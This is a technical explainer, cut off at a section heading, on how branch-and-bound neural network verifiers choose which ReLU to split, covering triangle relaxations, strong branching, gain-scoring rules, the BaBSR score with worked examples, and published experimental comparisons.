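# Branching heuristics for choosing which ReLU to split in neural network verification

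## What splitting a ReLU does and what makes a split good

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. In the standard case, the network is an image classifier, and the region contains every image made by changing each pixel of a correctly labeled photograph by at most a small amount ε. The goal is to prove that the network doesn't score a particular wrong label above the correct one for any of these images. Testing can find a counterexample but can't rule one out, because the region contains far too many images to check. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof, and a complete verifier always reaches the correct answer given enough time.

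The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound (Davis, Zhou et al., 2026, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*). They first try to settle the whole problem with a fast approximation. When that fails, they use a rule called a branching heuristic to pick one neuron, split the problem into two cases according to how that neuron behaves, and try again on each case. A moderately sized network has thousands of neurons to choose from. A good choice can finish the proof at once, while a bad one leaves two problems as hard as the original.

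### The property and the relaxation

Verifiers first convert every question into one form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding a final layer that gives the network a single output f, so that the property becomes the claim that f(x) > 0 for every input x in the region. For the classifier, f is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one. Properties that join several inequalities with "and" or "or" fit the same form with a few extra layers. The verifier then only has to determine the sign of the minimum of f. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by that margin. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

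The minimum is hard to find because of the ReLU, the function that most of these networks apply at each hidden neuron. A ReLU takes a value z, called the pre-activation, and outputs z when z is positive (the active phase) and zero otherwise (the inactive phase). It is linear within each phase. If the phase of every ReLU were known, f would be linear too, and finding its minimum would be a linear program, which solvers handle well. When the phases are unknown, the problem is NP-hard.

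Many phases are easy to settle, though. The verifier computes proven lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each pre-activation, for instance by passing the input ranges through the network layer by layer. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always active in the region, and one with u ≤ 0 is always inactive. The remaining neurons, with l < 0 < u, are called unstable, and only these are worth splitting.

For an unstable neuron the verifier substitutes a relaxation: a set of linear constraints loose enough to contain the true ReLU. The usual one is a triangle. If y is the neuron's output, the constraints are

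y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  and  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two lines follow the ReLU, and the third joins its end points at z = l and z = u. Between those points the third line lies above the ReLU, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero and the line is at −ul/(u − l). Minimising f over the triangles instead of the true ReLUs gives a lower bound on the true minimum of f. A positive bound proves the property. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the triangles may just be too loose.

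### Branch and bound

The algorithm in Bunel and colleagues keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with the original problem. It takes one off the list, splits it in two, and computes a lower bound for each half. It discards any half whose bound is positive, since no counterexample can be there, and returns the others to the list. It also evaluates the real network at promising inputs, such as the one where the relaxed minimum occurred. If f is negative there, the property is false and the search stops. The subproblems form a binary tree with the original problem as its root, and a proof is complete when every leaf has a positive bound. The search must end, because at worst the verifier fixes every phase and no relaxation remains, but with n unstable neurons the tree would then have 2ⁿ leaves.

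A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of one pixel. Bunel and colleagues found that this works well on small networks with few inputs but poorly on large convolutional ones, where splitting ReLUs works better.

The algorithm must also choose which open subproblem to take next. For a true property, this choice hardly matters. The verifier has to close every subproblem eventually, so the order does not change the total work, provided that the branching rule uses only information from the current subproblem. The size of a full proof therefore depends on the quality of the bounds and the choice of splits. For a false property, a lucky order can reach a counterexample early.

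Splitting a neuron removes its triangle relaxation, because the neuron's output is exactly zero in the inactive child and exactly z in the active child. Each child also gains a constraint, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, which excludes part of the input region.

That constraint leaves fewer inputs to allow for, so the verifier may be able to prove narrower limits l and u for other neurons, which mean smaller triangles. Sometimes a limit crosses zero, which settles that neuron's phase without splitting it. The constraints can also contradict one another, in which case the subproblem closes because no input satisfies it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, count both effects among the main ways a verifier prunes its tree.

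These side benefits take time to obtain. A split in one layer can affect the intermediate bounds, l and u, of every neuron in later layers, and updating them takes two computations per neuron. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, put the total in the thousands per subproblem for medium-sized convolutional networks. Their verifier computes intermediate bounds only once, at the root. This gives looser bounds but lets it visit more subproblems, which worked better in their experiments. Bunel and colleagues, however, saw large improvements from recomputing intermediate bounds on small, deep networks. How much a split achieves therefore depends on both the neuron and how much the verifier recomputes afterwards.

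A child's bound is never worse than its parent's when the triangle relaxation is solved exactly, but it can be with faster methods. CROWN, a widely used faster method, replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, chosen according to whether u or −l is larger. Tightening a limit can change that choice, and Davis and colleagues warn that the bounds can then get looser.

### A network with two neurons

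A small example makes the difference between a good split and a bad one concrete. Let

f = 3.6 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1),

with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1. Call the first ReLU neuron A and the second neuron B. The pre-activation of A ranges from l = −2 to u = 2, and that of B from l = −1 to u = 3, so both are unstable.

The property f > 0 is true. Both ReLU terms are convex functions of the inputs, so their sum is largest at a corner of the square. The terms are 2 and 1 at (1, 1) and 0 and 3 at (1, −1), and their sum is smaller at the other two corners. The largest sum is therefore 3, so the true minimum of f is 0.6.

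The verifier doesn't know this and has to work with triangles. Both neurons enter f with a minus sign, so the worst case for f is the largest output that each triangle permits, which lies on its upper line:

- output of A ≤ 2(x1 + x2 + 2)/4 = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1
- output of B ≤ 3(x1 − x2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75x1 − 0.75x2 + 1.5

Substituting both into f gives f ≥ 1.1 − 1.25x1 + 0.25x2. The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so the root bound is −0.4. Because this bound is negative, the verifier has to split. Working from the output back to the inputs, replacing each ReLU by a line, is called a backward pass, and the computation needed for a branching decision is often measured in these passes.

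At (1, −1), the true value is 0.6 but the bound is −0.4, and the entire gap of 1.0 comes from neuron A. The pre-activation of A is 0, where the upper line is at 1 but the true ReLU output is 0. Neuron B contributes no error because its pre-activation is 3, the top of its range, where the upper line meets the ReLU.

Suppose the verifier splits A. In the inactive half, A outputs zero and f ≥ 3.6 − (0.75x1 − 0.75x2 + 1.5) = 2.1 − 0.75x1 + 0.75x2. In the active half, A outputs x1 + x2 and f ≥ 2.1 − 1.75x1 − 0.25x2. The minimum values of these bounds are 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. Both are positive, so the proof is done. Splitting B instead gives a very good bound in the inactive half but no improvement in the active half, because B's triangle did not cause the problem at (1, −1). The verifier still has to split A in that half. The table lists every subproblem in the two trees.

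| Subproblem | Linear lower bound on f | Where it is smallest | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1.1 − 1.25x1 + 0.25x2 | (1, −1) | −0.4 |
| A inactive | 2.1 − 0.75x1 + 0.75x2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 |
| A active | 2.1 − 1.75x1 − 0.25x2 | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
| B inactive | 2.6 − 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 | (0, 1) | 2.1 |
| B active | 1.6 − 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 | (1, −1) | −0.4 |
| B active, A inactive | 2.6 − x1 + x2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 |
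| B active, A active | 2.6 − 2x1 | (1, 1) | 0.6 |

Starting with A, the tree has three nodes: the root and two closed children. Starting with B, it has five.

The bound of 2.1 for "B inactive" uses the split's constraint x1 − x2 + 1 ≤ 0, which excludes the corner (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1) as the worst point. Setting B's output to zero without applying the constraint would give 1.6. Applying the constraint and also recomputing A's limits, which shrink from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1] in this half, would give 2.6. All three methods give the same values for the other child bounds in the example. Recomputation doesn't change the bound for the active half of B because A still ranges from −2 to 2 there.

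*Learning to Split* (2025) gives a similar example using a toy network. Splitting one neuron closes a branch immediately, because the bounds there contradict the condition that a counterexample would have to satisfy. Splitting a different neuron only adds the constraint x1 ≤ x2 in one branch and x1 ≥ x2 in the other, which closes neither branch.

### Strong branching and its price

The gain is the rise in the lower bound from a subproblem to one of its children. Neuron A has gains of 1.0 and 0.5, and neuron B has gains of 2.5 and 0. We can compare them because the example is small enough to compute all four child bounds. In principle, a verifier can do the same at every step. Under this rule, called strong branching, the verifier computes the real bounds of both children for each unstable ReLU, then splits on the neuron with the best pair of gains.

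The idea comes from integer programming, the field that optimises over variables restricted to whole numbers. Its methods carry over fairly directly, since a verifier can write each ReLU's phase as a variable that is 0 or 1. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, describe strong branching as producing significantly smaller trees than any other known rule, and *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (2025) still gives it that standing. (Some of this literature shortens "full strong branching" to FSB. In verification papers FSB means filtered smart branching, a much cheaper method.)

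Strong branching computes two child bounds for every candidate. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, worked with a small image classifier that has two convolutional layers and 3,172 ReLUs. A typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable ReLUs, so a single decision would require solving about 2,600 linear programs. Lu and Kumar used strong branching only to produce training examples for a learned rule, and even then they tried only about 140 neurons per subproblem, which took roughly 200 seconds. At that rate, a decision over all 1,300 would take about half an hour, and a hundred decisions would take about two days. Lu and Kumar's baseline method needed several hundred branches on average for the properties they classed as easy.

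Replacing each linear program with a backward pass makes every child bound much faster to compute, but each neuron still needs two. Since running time is roughly the number of nodes times the time spent on each, a rule this slow can build the smallest tree and still take the longest. De Palma and colleagues call full strong branching impractical for verification. Verifiers instead use estimates of the gain. The best known is BaBSR, the score of Bunel and colleagues, which rates all neurons in one backward pass. Strong branching remains the standard that such estimates are meant to approximate.

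### Merging two gains into one score

Strong branching, as stated, leaves open how to combine each candidate's two gains into one number for ranking. The simplest options are the smaller gain, the larger gain, their sum, and their product. These options don't all rank the candidates the same way, even in the two-neuron example.

| Score | A (gains 1.0 and 0.5) | B (gains 2.5 and 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
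| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Product | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Linear score, μ = 1/6 | 0.58 | 0.42 | A |
| Capped average | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |

Minimum and product lead to the tree with three nodes, maximum and sum to the one with five.

The case for the minimum is that a proof has to close both children. A large gain in one child doesn't help with the other, and a child with no gain is the same problem as the parent with one fewer neuron to split. De Palma and colleagues favour the minimum because it prioritises splits that improve both children, which keeps the tree balanced. Bunel and colleagues also take the minimum when they choose which input to split, and mention the maximum and the product as possible replacements. The advantage of the maximum is that it favours splits that are likely to close one child outright, leaving the verifier with one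 subproblem instead of two.

The linear score in the table is an older compromise from integer programming. It is (1 − μ) times the smaller gain plus μ times the larger, with μ between 0 and 1. Setting μ to 0 gives the minimum, 1 gives the maximum, and 1/2 gives the same ranking as the sum. In the example, the two neurons tie at μ = 1/4, and any larger value selects B. The usual recommendation is μ = 1/6, which is low enough to avoid selecting B here.

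Integer programming solvers now mostly use the product. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, cite a measurement in which switching from the linear score to the product cut the number of nodes by 34% and computing time by 14%. Dey and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with the product giving slightly smaller trees on eight of their ten problem types. A gain of zero makes the product zero, so a split with gains of 2.5 and 0 ties with one whose gains are both 0. Solvers avoid this by replacing any gain below a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶, with that constant.

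In verification, a child closes as soon as its bound passes zero, and none of the four simple scores accounts for this. The inactive child of B gained 2.5, but anything above 0.4 would have closed it, so the sum overrates B by counting the rest of the gain. Lu and Kumar cap each child's bound at zero before adding the two rises, then divide by the largest possible total. On the example, A gets the full score of 1 because both of its children close, and B gets 0.5. They report that this measure worked better than the minimum and the maximum in their experiments, but they give no figures for the comparison. The cap looks like an easy improvement for any verifier that computes real child bounds. It would be harder to apply to quick estimates, whose absolute size may be well off even when their ranking is good.

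Davis and colleagues score splits with another formula, a·b/(a + b + 1), where a and b measure the progress in the two children. In one of their two verifiers, progress is the number of other neurons whose phases the split fixes. A split that fixes nine neurons in one child and one in the other scores about 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for a split that fixes five in each.

### Why the best single step can lead to a larger tree

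All of these scores measure the effect of a single split, but the size of the tree also depends on the splits that follow. In the example, lowering the constant in f from 3.6 to 3.4 reduces every bound by 0.2. All four gains stay the same, and so do all the scores except the capped average. But the active child of A now has a bound of −0.1 and needs a further split on B. The tree that starts with A therefore grows to five nodes, while the tree that starts with B stays at five. The minimum still ranks A well ahead of B, even though starting with A no longer gives a smaller tree.

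The missing quantity is the gap, the distance that the bound still has to rise before a subproblem closes. Le Bodic and Nemhauser studied its effect in a stripped-down model. Suppose that a split always raises the bound by l in one child and by r in the other, and that it can be repeated as often as necessary. (Here l and r are gains, not limits on a neuron.) The number of nodes t(G) needed to close a gap G is then 1 when G ≤ 0, and otherwise

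t(G) = 1 + t(G − l) + t(G − r).

They compared a split with gains of 10 and 10 to one with gains of 2 and 49. The product ranks the balanced split higher, by 100 to 98, and so does the linear score with μ = 1/6, by 10 to about 9.8. This ranking is correct for gaps up to 40 but wrong for larger ones. At a gap of 1,000, the balanced split gives a tree 323 million times as large as the lopsided split does, because it doubles the number of open subproblems every 10 units, while each lopsided split produces one child that is 49 units closer to done. For large gaps, each additional unit of gap multiplies the size of the balanced tree by about 1.071 and that of the lopsided tree by about 1.049, and the difference compounds over a thousand units.

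Balance is therefore a good guide when a subproblem is nearly closed, but less reliable near the top of a deep tree. The numbers may not fully carry over to neural networks, because a ReLU can be split only once on the way from the root to a leaf, and its gains change as the verifier fixes other neurons. *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019) considers the version in which each split can be used only a limited number of times on any path, and proves that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even when all the gains are known in advance and never change. For integer programs, *Compressing Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2022) cites a proof that finding the smallest tree built from single-variable splits is also NP-hard. A branching rule that always finds the smallest tree is therefore not a realistic goal.

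Strong branching looks only one step ahead, but the trees it produces can be close to the smallest possible. Dey and colleagues compared the two on ten types of integer program, with 100 instances of each, and found that strong branching stayed within a factor of two on average for every type. For a production-planning problem called lot-sizing, the smallest tree averaged 111.5 nodes, compared with 131.1 for strong branching with the product score and 651.6 for random choices. Strong branching did worst on a portfolio problem, where it needed 171.1 nodes and the smallest tree had 97.4. These results are encouraging, but the instances had at most 20 variables, because finding the smallest tree takes so much computation, whereas a verifier may face a thousand unstable ReLUs. Dey and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to larger problems.

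The same paper constructs problems with 2n variables on which strong branching produces a tree of at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, even though a tree of at most 4n + 1 nodes can solve them. The smaller tree splits on variables that already have whole-number values in the relaxed solution, where a split appears pointless.

Neuron B is the ReLU counterpart of such a variable. Its relaxation was exact at the relaxed minimum, so that point remained feasible in the active child and the child's bound could not rise. The same holds for any neuron whose relaxation is exact at the minimum, unless the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds. The minimum and product scoring rules both give such a neuron a score of zero, which is usually right, as it was for B. But the construction of Dey and colleagues shows that in integer programs, a split with no immediate gain can make all the later splits effective.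 Their result cannot establish whether trained networks often contain neurons that behave this way.

Davis and colleagues argue that in verification, too, a neuron that looks promising on local information may lead to little progress further down, while one that looks mediocre may help over several splits, for example by settling the phases of other neurons. A wasted split does the most harm near the root, because it leaves two children that both need nearly all of the remaining work. Lu and Kumar observed that a rule that chooses badly on one subproblem tends to choose badly on both of its children, since they resemble their parent. They also found that a few poor decisions early or midway through a proof can substantially increase the number of splits, but that poor decisions close to the leaves do much less harm.

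## Scoring every neuron in one backward pass with BaBSR

BaBSR chooses a split without computing any child bounds. A verifier can get a quick lower bound for a subproblem from one backward pass through the network, and Bunel and colleagues found that the numbers from this pass can also be used to roughly estimate how much each split would improve the bound.

BaBSR is the name of both the score and the complete verifier that Bunel and colleagues built around it. De Palma and colleagues call the score alone SR, for "smart ReLU". The verifier α,β-CROWN still uses the score as a first filter. Its default rule takes the few candidates with the best BaBSR scores and then computes bounds to choose among them, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026).

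### The bound behind the score

The backward pass comes from Wong and Kolter's paper on training robust classifiers, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017). They needed bounds for every training image and couldn't solve a linear program each time, so they used the dual, a companion problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound, even if it isn't the best one. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

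The pass works like the hand calculation for the two-neuron network in the previous section. It starts at the output, where f is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The weight on a neuron's output y is its output coefficient a. For each unstable neuron, the pass replaces a·y with a lower bound in terms of the pre-activation z. The upper line of the triangle has slope s = u/(u − l).

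- If a is negative, the worst case for f is a large output, so the pass uses the upper line, y ≤ s(z − l).
- If a is positive, the worst case is a small output, so the pass uses a lower line, y ≥ s·z.

The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter fix it at s, which makes it parallel to the upper line, so one formula covers both cases:

a·y ≥ s·a·z + s·l·max(−a, 0).

The last term shows how much the relaxation loosens the bound. It is zero when a is positive, and because l is below zero, it is negative when a is negative.

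The pre-activation z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias b. The term s·a·z is therefore the sum of a constant, s·a·b, and a linear part that the pass carries back to the previous layer, where it contributes to the neurons' coefficients. For a neuron that is always active, the pass carries back a·z unchanged, and for one that is always inactive, it carries back nothing. At the input, the pass has a constant plus a linear function of x. The minimum of that function over a box is easy to find because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

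One sweep produces both a lower bound on f and the coefficient a of every neuron. It takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### The two estimated gains

Before a split, an unstable neuron adds s·a·b + s·l·max(−a, 0) to the constant. In the inactive child its output is zero, so it adds nothing. In the active child its output equals z, so it adds a·b. Subtracting the old contribution from each of these gives the two estimates:

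g(inactive) = −s·a·b − s·l·max(−a, 0)

g(active) = g(inactive) + a·b

The BaBSR score is the absolute value of the smaller of g(inactive) and g(active), |min(g(inactive), g(active))|, and the verifier splits the neuron with the largest score. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) derives its estimate from the dual in the same way, using the fact that a neuron's relaxation term disappears once the verifier splits it.

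Anyone who implements the score from the papers should watch the signs. De Palma and colleagues write it with a maximum where Bunel and colleagues have a minimum, but the two formulas agree, because the maximum applies to terms with the opposite sign. (The variant inside filtered smart branching, which a later section covers, keeps the other estimate of the pair.)

The estimates cover only the change in the constant. A split also changes the linear part, because the neuron's weights were multiplied by s·a in the backward pass before the split and are multiplied by either zero or a after it. This changes every coefficient in the earlier layers and the final function of x. To account for this, the verifier would have to redo the rest of the backward pass for each child, which means two full or partial passes per neuron. Bunel and colleagues leave it out because, on the data sets they looked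 at, the change in the constant usually dominated when the weights and biases within each layer were of similar size.

The estimates also reuse the old intermediate bounds for all other neurons, although the split may allow tighter ones. They leave out the constraint z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0 that each child gains, so they don't account for whether a split excludes the worst input.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends BaBSR to activation functions other than the ReLU and compares it with a score that keeps the linear part, using linear bounds stored from the initial verification as a shortcut to the input. Each test used up to 100 CIFAR-10 problems that a plain backward pass could not settle. For networks with four layers of 100 neurons, keeping the linear part raised the number of problems proved from 34 to 57 with sigmoid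 activations and from 9 to 56 with sine activations. On the largest network with GeLU activations, the number fell slightly, from 39 to 36. Dropping the linear part can therefore greatly reduce the number of problems proved, but these activation functions are curved, and the loss may be smaller for ReLU networks.

### The two neurons again

In the example from the previous section,

f = 3.6 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1),

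both output coefficients are −1. Neuron A has l = −2, u = 2 and b = 0, so its slope is s = 0.5. Its estimated gains are

g(inactive) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and g(active) = 1 + 0 = 1.

Neuron B has l = −1, u = 3 and b = 1, so s = 0.75 and

g(inactive) = 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 and g(active) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

BaBSR scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, so it picks A, the better choice, which leads to the tree with three nodes. The individual estimates are less accurate than the ranking, though, and the next table shows where they differ from the real gains.

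| Child | Estimated gain (change in the constant) | Change in the linear part | Effect of the child's constraint | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A inactive | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A active | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B inactive | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| B active | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The linear part is −1.25x1 + 0.25x2 at the root, with a minimum of −1.5, and −1.75x1 − 0.25x2 in the active child of A, with a minimum of −2. This drop of 0.5 cancels half of the estimated gain of 1. In the active child of B, the same effect cancels the entire gain of 0.5 that BaBSR estimates.

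### Why the bias matters so much

When a neuron's coefficient a is negative and b lies between l and u, the smaller estimate equals |a| times the vertical gap between the upper line and the true ReLU at z = b. For A, the gap at z = 0 is 1. For B, the upper line is at 1.5 and the ReLU is at 1 when z = 1, so the gap is 0.5.

The gap at the relaxed minimum, where z is 0 for A and 3 for B, is the one that loosens the bound. BaBSR instead measures the gap at b, the pre-activation when all the neuron's inputs are zero. b happens to equal z at the relaxed minimum for A, but not for B.

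This makes the score depend on the choice of origin for the inputs. Suppose we measure x1 from a different origin, so that it runs from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. The two neurons then become ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The problem, l, u and the real gains are unchanged, but the biases are now −1 and 0, and the estimated gains become 0.5 and 1.5 for A and 0.75 and 0.75 for B. BaBSR now picks B, and the tree has five nodes.

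Image classifiers often take pixel values between 0 and 1. The bias of a neuron in the first layer is then its pre-activation for an all-black image, which may be far from the region the verifier has to check. An implementer can remove this effect from the first layer by measuring every input from the center of the region and adjusting the biases to match. This takes almost no work, but it doesn't help in later layers, where b is the pre-activation when every neuron in the previous layer outputs zero.

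A positive coefficient causes a different problem. The relaxation term is then zero, so the estimates reduce to −s·a·b and (1 − s)·a·b. These have opposite signs unless b is zero. The smaller one predicts a drop in the bound, which the absolute value turns into a positive score. With a = 2, s = 0.5 and b = 3, for example, the estimates are −3 and 3 and the score is 3, so the neuron ranks well because one of its children looks worse than the parent. The drop is predicted because the estimates leave out the linear part. An exactly solved triangle relaxation never gets looser after a split.

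### Backup scores and sparse layers

The ranking says little when every score is close to zero. Bunel and colleagues advise switching to another method at that point, such as a random choice that favors some layers over others. De Palma and colleagues describe a more systematic fallback. If the best score is below a threshold, the verifier ranks the neurons by a backup score,

t = −s·l·max(−a, 0).

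The factor −s·l equals −ul/(u − l), the intercept of the upper line. This is the largest gap between the triangle and the true ReLU. The backup score multiplies this gap by the size of the coefficient, and is zero for every neuron with a positive coefficient. The implementer has to set the threshold, and a suitable value depends on the scale of f.

The backup score doesn't contain b, so moving the origin of the inputs doesn't change it. In the example, A scores 1 and B scores 0.75 in both versions of the problem, so the backup score selects A each time.

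Shi and colleagues point out that the original BaBSR had no backup score, and they measured the effect of adding one on a ReLU network. The verifier proved 45.6% of the properties without the backup score, 46.2% with it, and 45.0% using only the backup score. The choice hardly mattered on this benchmark, and the bias terms, which make up most of the main formula, added at most 1.2 percentage points to the result from the backup score alone.

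The remaining rule concerns convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer, so the layer's full weight matrix is mostly zeros. Bunel and colleagues observed that splits in the sparsest layer often improved the bound less than splits elsewhere. When a network has a large convolutional layer with a small kernel, BaBSR therefore ignores that layer's neurons until the scores in all other layers are relatively small.

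This rule can exclude most of the network. The smaller of the two digit classifiers in their main experiments has 1,226 ReLUs, 784 of them in the first layer. Each ReLU in that layer receives input from at most 16 of the 784 pixels, so about 98% of the layer's weight matrix is zero. If the verifier postpones this layer, it has at most 442 neurons to choose from.

After choosing a neuron, Bunel and colleagues' verifier sets the neuron's upper bound to zero in one child and its lower bound to zero in the other. It then updates the intermediate bounds with two fast methods, interval arithmetic and the backward pass, and keeps the tighter result. It solves a linear program only for each child's final lower bound. The loose bounds and rough scores lead to more splits, but each split takes little computation, and Bunel and colleagues found this trade-off often worthwhile.

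### The first experiments

When BaBSR appeared, there were few ReLU rankings to compare it with. Among earlier verifiers, Planet had no rule for ordering its splits, Reluplex favored ReLUs that its solver had to repair often, and Neurify ranked ReLUs by gradients (see the next section).

Bunel and colleagues tested these and other verifiers on two classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits, trained for robustness. The full network has 4,804 ReLUs, and the reduced one has the same structure with 1,226. They made the reduced network because each linear program took more than two seconds on the full one, which left time for few splits. On the reduced network, each took 0.17 seconds. They generated 1,200 properties for the reduced network and 1,000 for the full one by varying the image and the size ε of the allowed change. Each verifier had one processor core and one hour per property.

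Bunel and colleagues compared the verifiers with MIPplanet, which encodes each ReLU's phase as a binary variable and solves the whole problem with Gurobi, a commercial integer programming solver. They first ran every verifier on the easy properties, those that MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and a method called reluBaB timed out on all of them. BaBSB, which splits the input region instead of ReLUs, settled some but did much worse than MIPplanet. Only BaBSR and a verifier called ERAN did at least about as well as MIPplanet and went on to the full test.

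We can't attribute all of this result to the BaBSR score. ReluBaB chooses poorly because it splits the first unstable ReLU it finds, but it also recomputes all the intermediate bounds with linear programs for every subproblem. That takes two programs for each of more than a thousand neurons, so a single round could use up most of the 100 seconds. Planet and Reluplex use a slower linear programming solver than BaBSR does. Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's lead over these two to its ability to stop early as well as to its ranking.

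Lu and Kumar also tested Neurify on the 200 properties of the robust MNIST network that BaBSR had solved fastest, each within a minute. They gave Neurify two minutes per property, and it timed out on 183 of them. The sample favors BaBSR because they chose it by BaBSR's solving times, but such a large gap is hard to explain by selection alone.

In the full test on the reduced network, BaBSR was well ahead of MIPplanet on easy properties. Its lead shrank as the properties got harder, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest ones. MIPplanet overtook it because of true properties, where the verifier has to close the entire tree. On the full network, BaBSR was ahead throughout, by an especially large margin on false properties. On a separate set of 27 small networks, as on the reduced network, BaBSR was ahead on easy properties and behind on difficult ones.

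### Why the integer programming solver caught up

Bunel and colleagues suggest that after a certain number of splits, BaBSR's rough estimates no longer represent the real gains fairly. The results on the full network fit this explanation. Its linear programs are so slow that a verifier can make at most a tenth as many splits in an hour as on the reduced network, so BaBSR may never reach the depth at which its estimates fail.

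The idea is plausible because once the verifier has split the neurons with large scores, the remaining scores are small and similar, so the effects that the score leaves out may determine which neuron is best. But the experiment doesn't compare estimated and real gains at different depths, so it can't confirm this.

MIPplanet may also be stronger on small problems. Lu and Kumar trained new MNIST networks with the same layer sizes, plus a deeper one, and found a similar reversal.

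| Network | BaBSR, mean time | BaBSR, mean branches | MIPplanet, mean time | MIPplanet, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,226 ReLUs | 878 s | 2,659 | 411 s | 0% |
| 4,804 ReLUs | 1,888 s | 400 | 3,567 s | 99% |
| 5,196 ReLUs, deeper | 1,895 s | 212 | 3,438 s | 83% |

Lu and Kumar chose the properties by searching for the largest ε that BaBSR could handle within a time limit, so BaBSR never timed out and the comparison on the larger networks favors it. On the small network, MIPplanet was still twice as fast. They conclude that integer programming with a commercial solver may be the most effective method for networks of this size.

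Their results also include a test of whether poor splits are to blame. Their learned branching rule, running with the same bounding methods as BaBSR, cut the average number of branches on the small network from 2,659 to 1,550. It still took 623 seconds on average, compared with 411 for MIPplanet. Better splits closed a little over half of the gap. The score was probably part of the problem on small networks, but Gurobi's other techniques seem to have mattered too. Gurobi can add constraints that tighten the relaxation before it makes any split, and Lu and Kumar suspect that it did so here.

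### Neurons that move together

BaBSR has a clearer weakness on networks whose neurons are strongly correlated, because its estimates treat every other neuron as unaffected by the split. A very small network is enough to show the problem. Let

f = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

with x between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs are copies of each other, so f is always 0.2. The relaxation treats them separately, though, and allows the first to be 0 while the second is 0.5. The root bound is therefore −0.3.

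The first copy has a positive coefficient and no bias, so both of its estimated gains are zero. But if the verifier splits it and recomputes the intermediate bounds, x is at most 0 in one child and at least 0 in the other. This also fixes the phase of the second copy, so both children get the exact bound of 0.2, a real gain of 0.5 each. BaBSR gives the second copy a score of 0.5 and would split it instead, which also finishes the proof. In a larger network, however, a neuron whose split would fix the phases of many others can have a score of zero and never be selected.

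Bunel and colleagues built a data set called TwinStream to study this effect. Each network consists of two streams with the same weights and inputs. The last layer subtracts one stream's output from the other's and adds a positive margin. As in the small example, the output always equals the margin, so every property is true, but a verifier has to prove this using relaxations that don't link the streams. The set has 81 networks, with two to five layers and at most 25 neurons per layer in each stream.

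MIPplanet did best on TwinStream, and the methods that split the input region did worst. Among the methods that split ReLUs, BaBSR and reluBaB came last. Bunel and colleagues explain that reluBaB spends too long recomputing bounds, while the BaBSR score becomes too inaccurate to be useful when neurons in a layer are highly correlated. If the weights into two neurons have a correlation of one, fixing the phase of the first can fix that of the second, and the BaBSR score does not account for this because it holds everything else constant.

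BaBSRL, the proposed fix for BaBSR, keeps the same score but improves the bounds that go into it. After each split, it uses linear programs to recompute the intermediate bounds only in the layer that feeds the chosen ReLU and its neighbors, and updates the other layers with the faster methods. Because the linear programs include the new constraint on z, the recomputed bounds can reflect how that constraint also restricts correlated neurons. The next round of scores then starts from tighter l and u. On TwinStream, BaBSRL did better than both BaBSR and reluBaB, though not as well as MIPplanet.

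The repair takes effect only after BaBSRL has chosen a neuron. The score used to make that choice still gives no credit for the other neurons that the split will settle, so BaBSRL can miss the most useful split in the layer, just as BaBSR does. Bunel and colleagues expect BaBSRL to be the better option for large networks with highly correlated layers, where MIPplanet is likely to be too slow. However, TwinStream contains only small networks with random weights, and they caution that such weights may not represent real use.

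## Scores from gradients, interval balance and relaxation error

BaBSR estimates how far the bound would rise after a split. Other rules instead rank neurons by something easier to measure, such as how strongly a neuron influences the output or how loose its triangle relaxation is. None of these local scores needs much more computation than BaBSR, and some need far less. Most have a plausible justification, but few experiments test the ranking separately from the rest of the verifier.

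### The gradient score in Neurify

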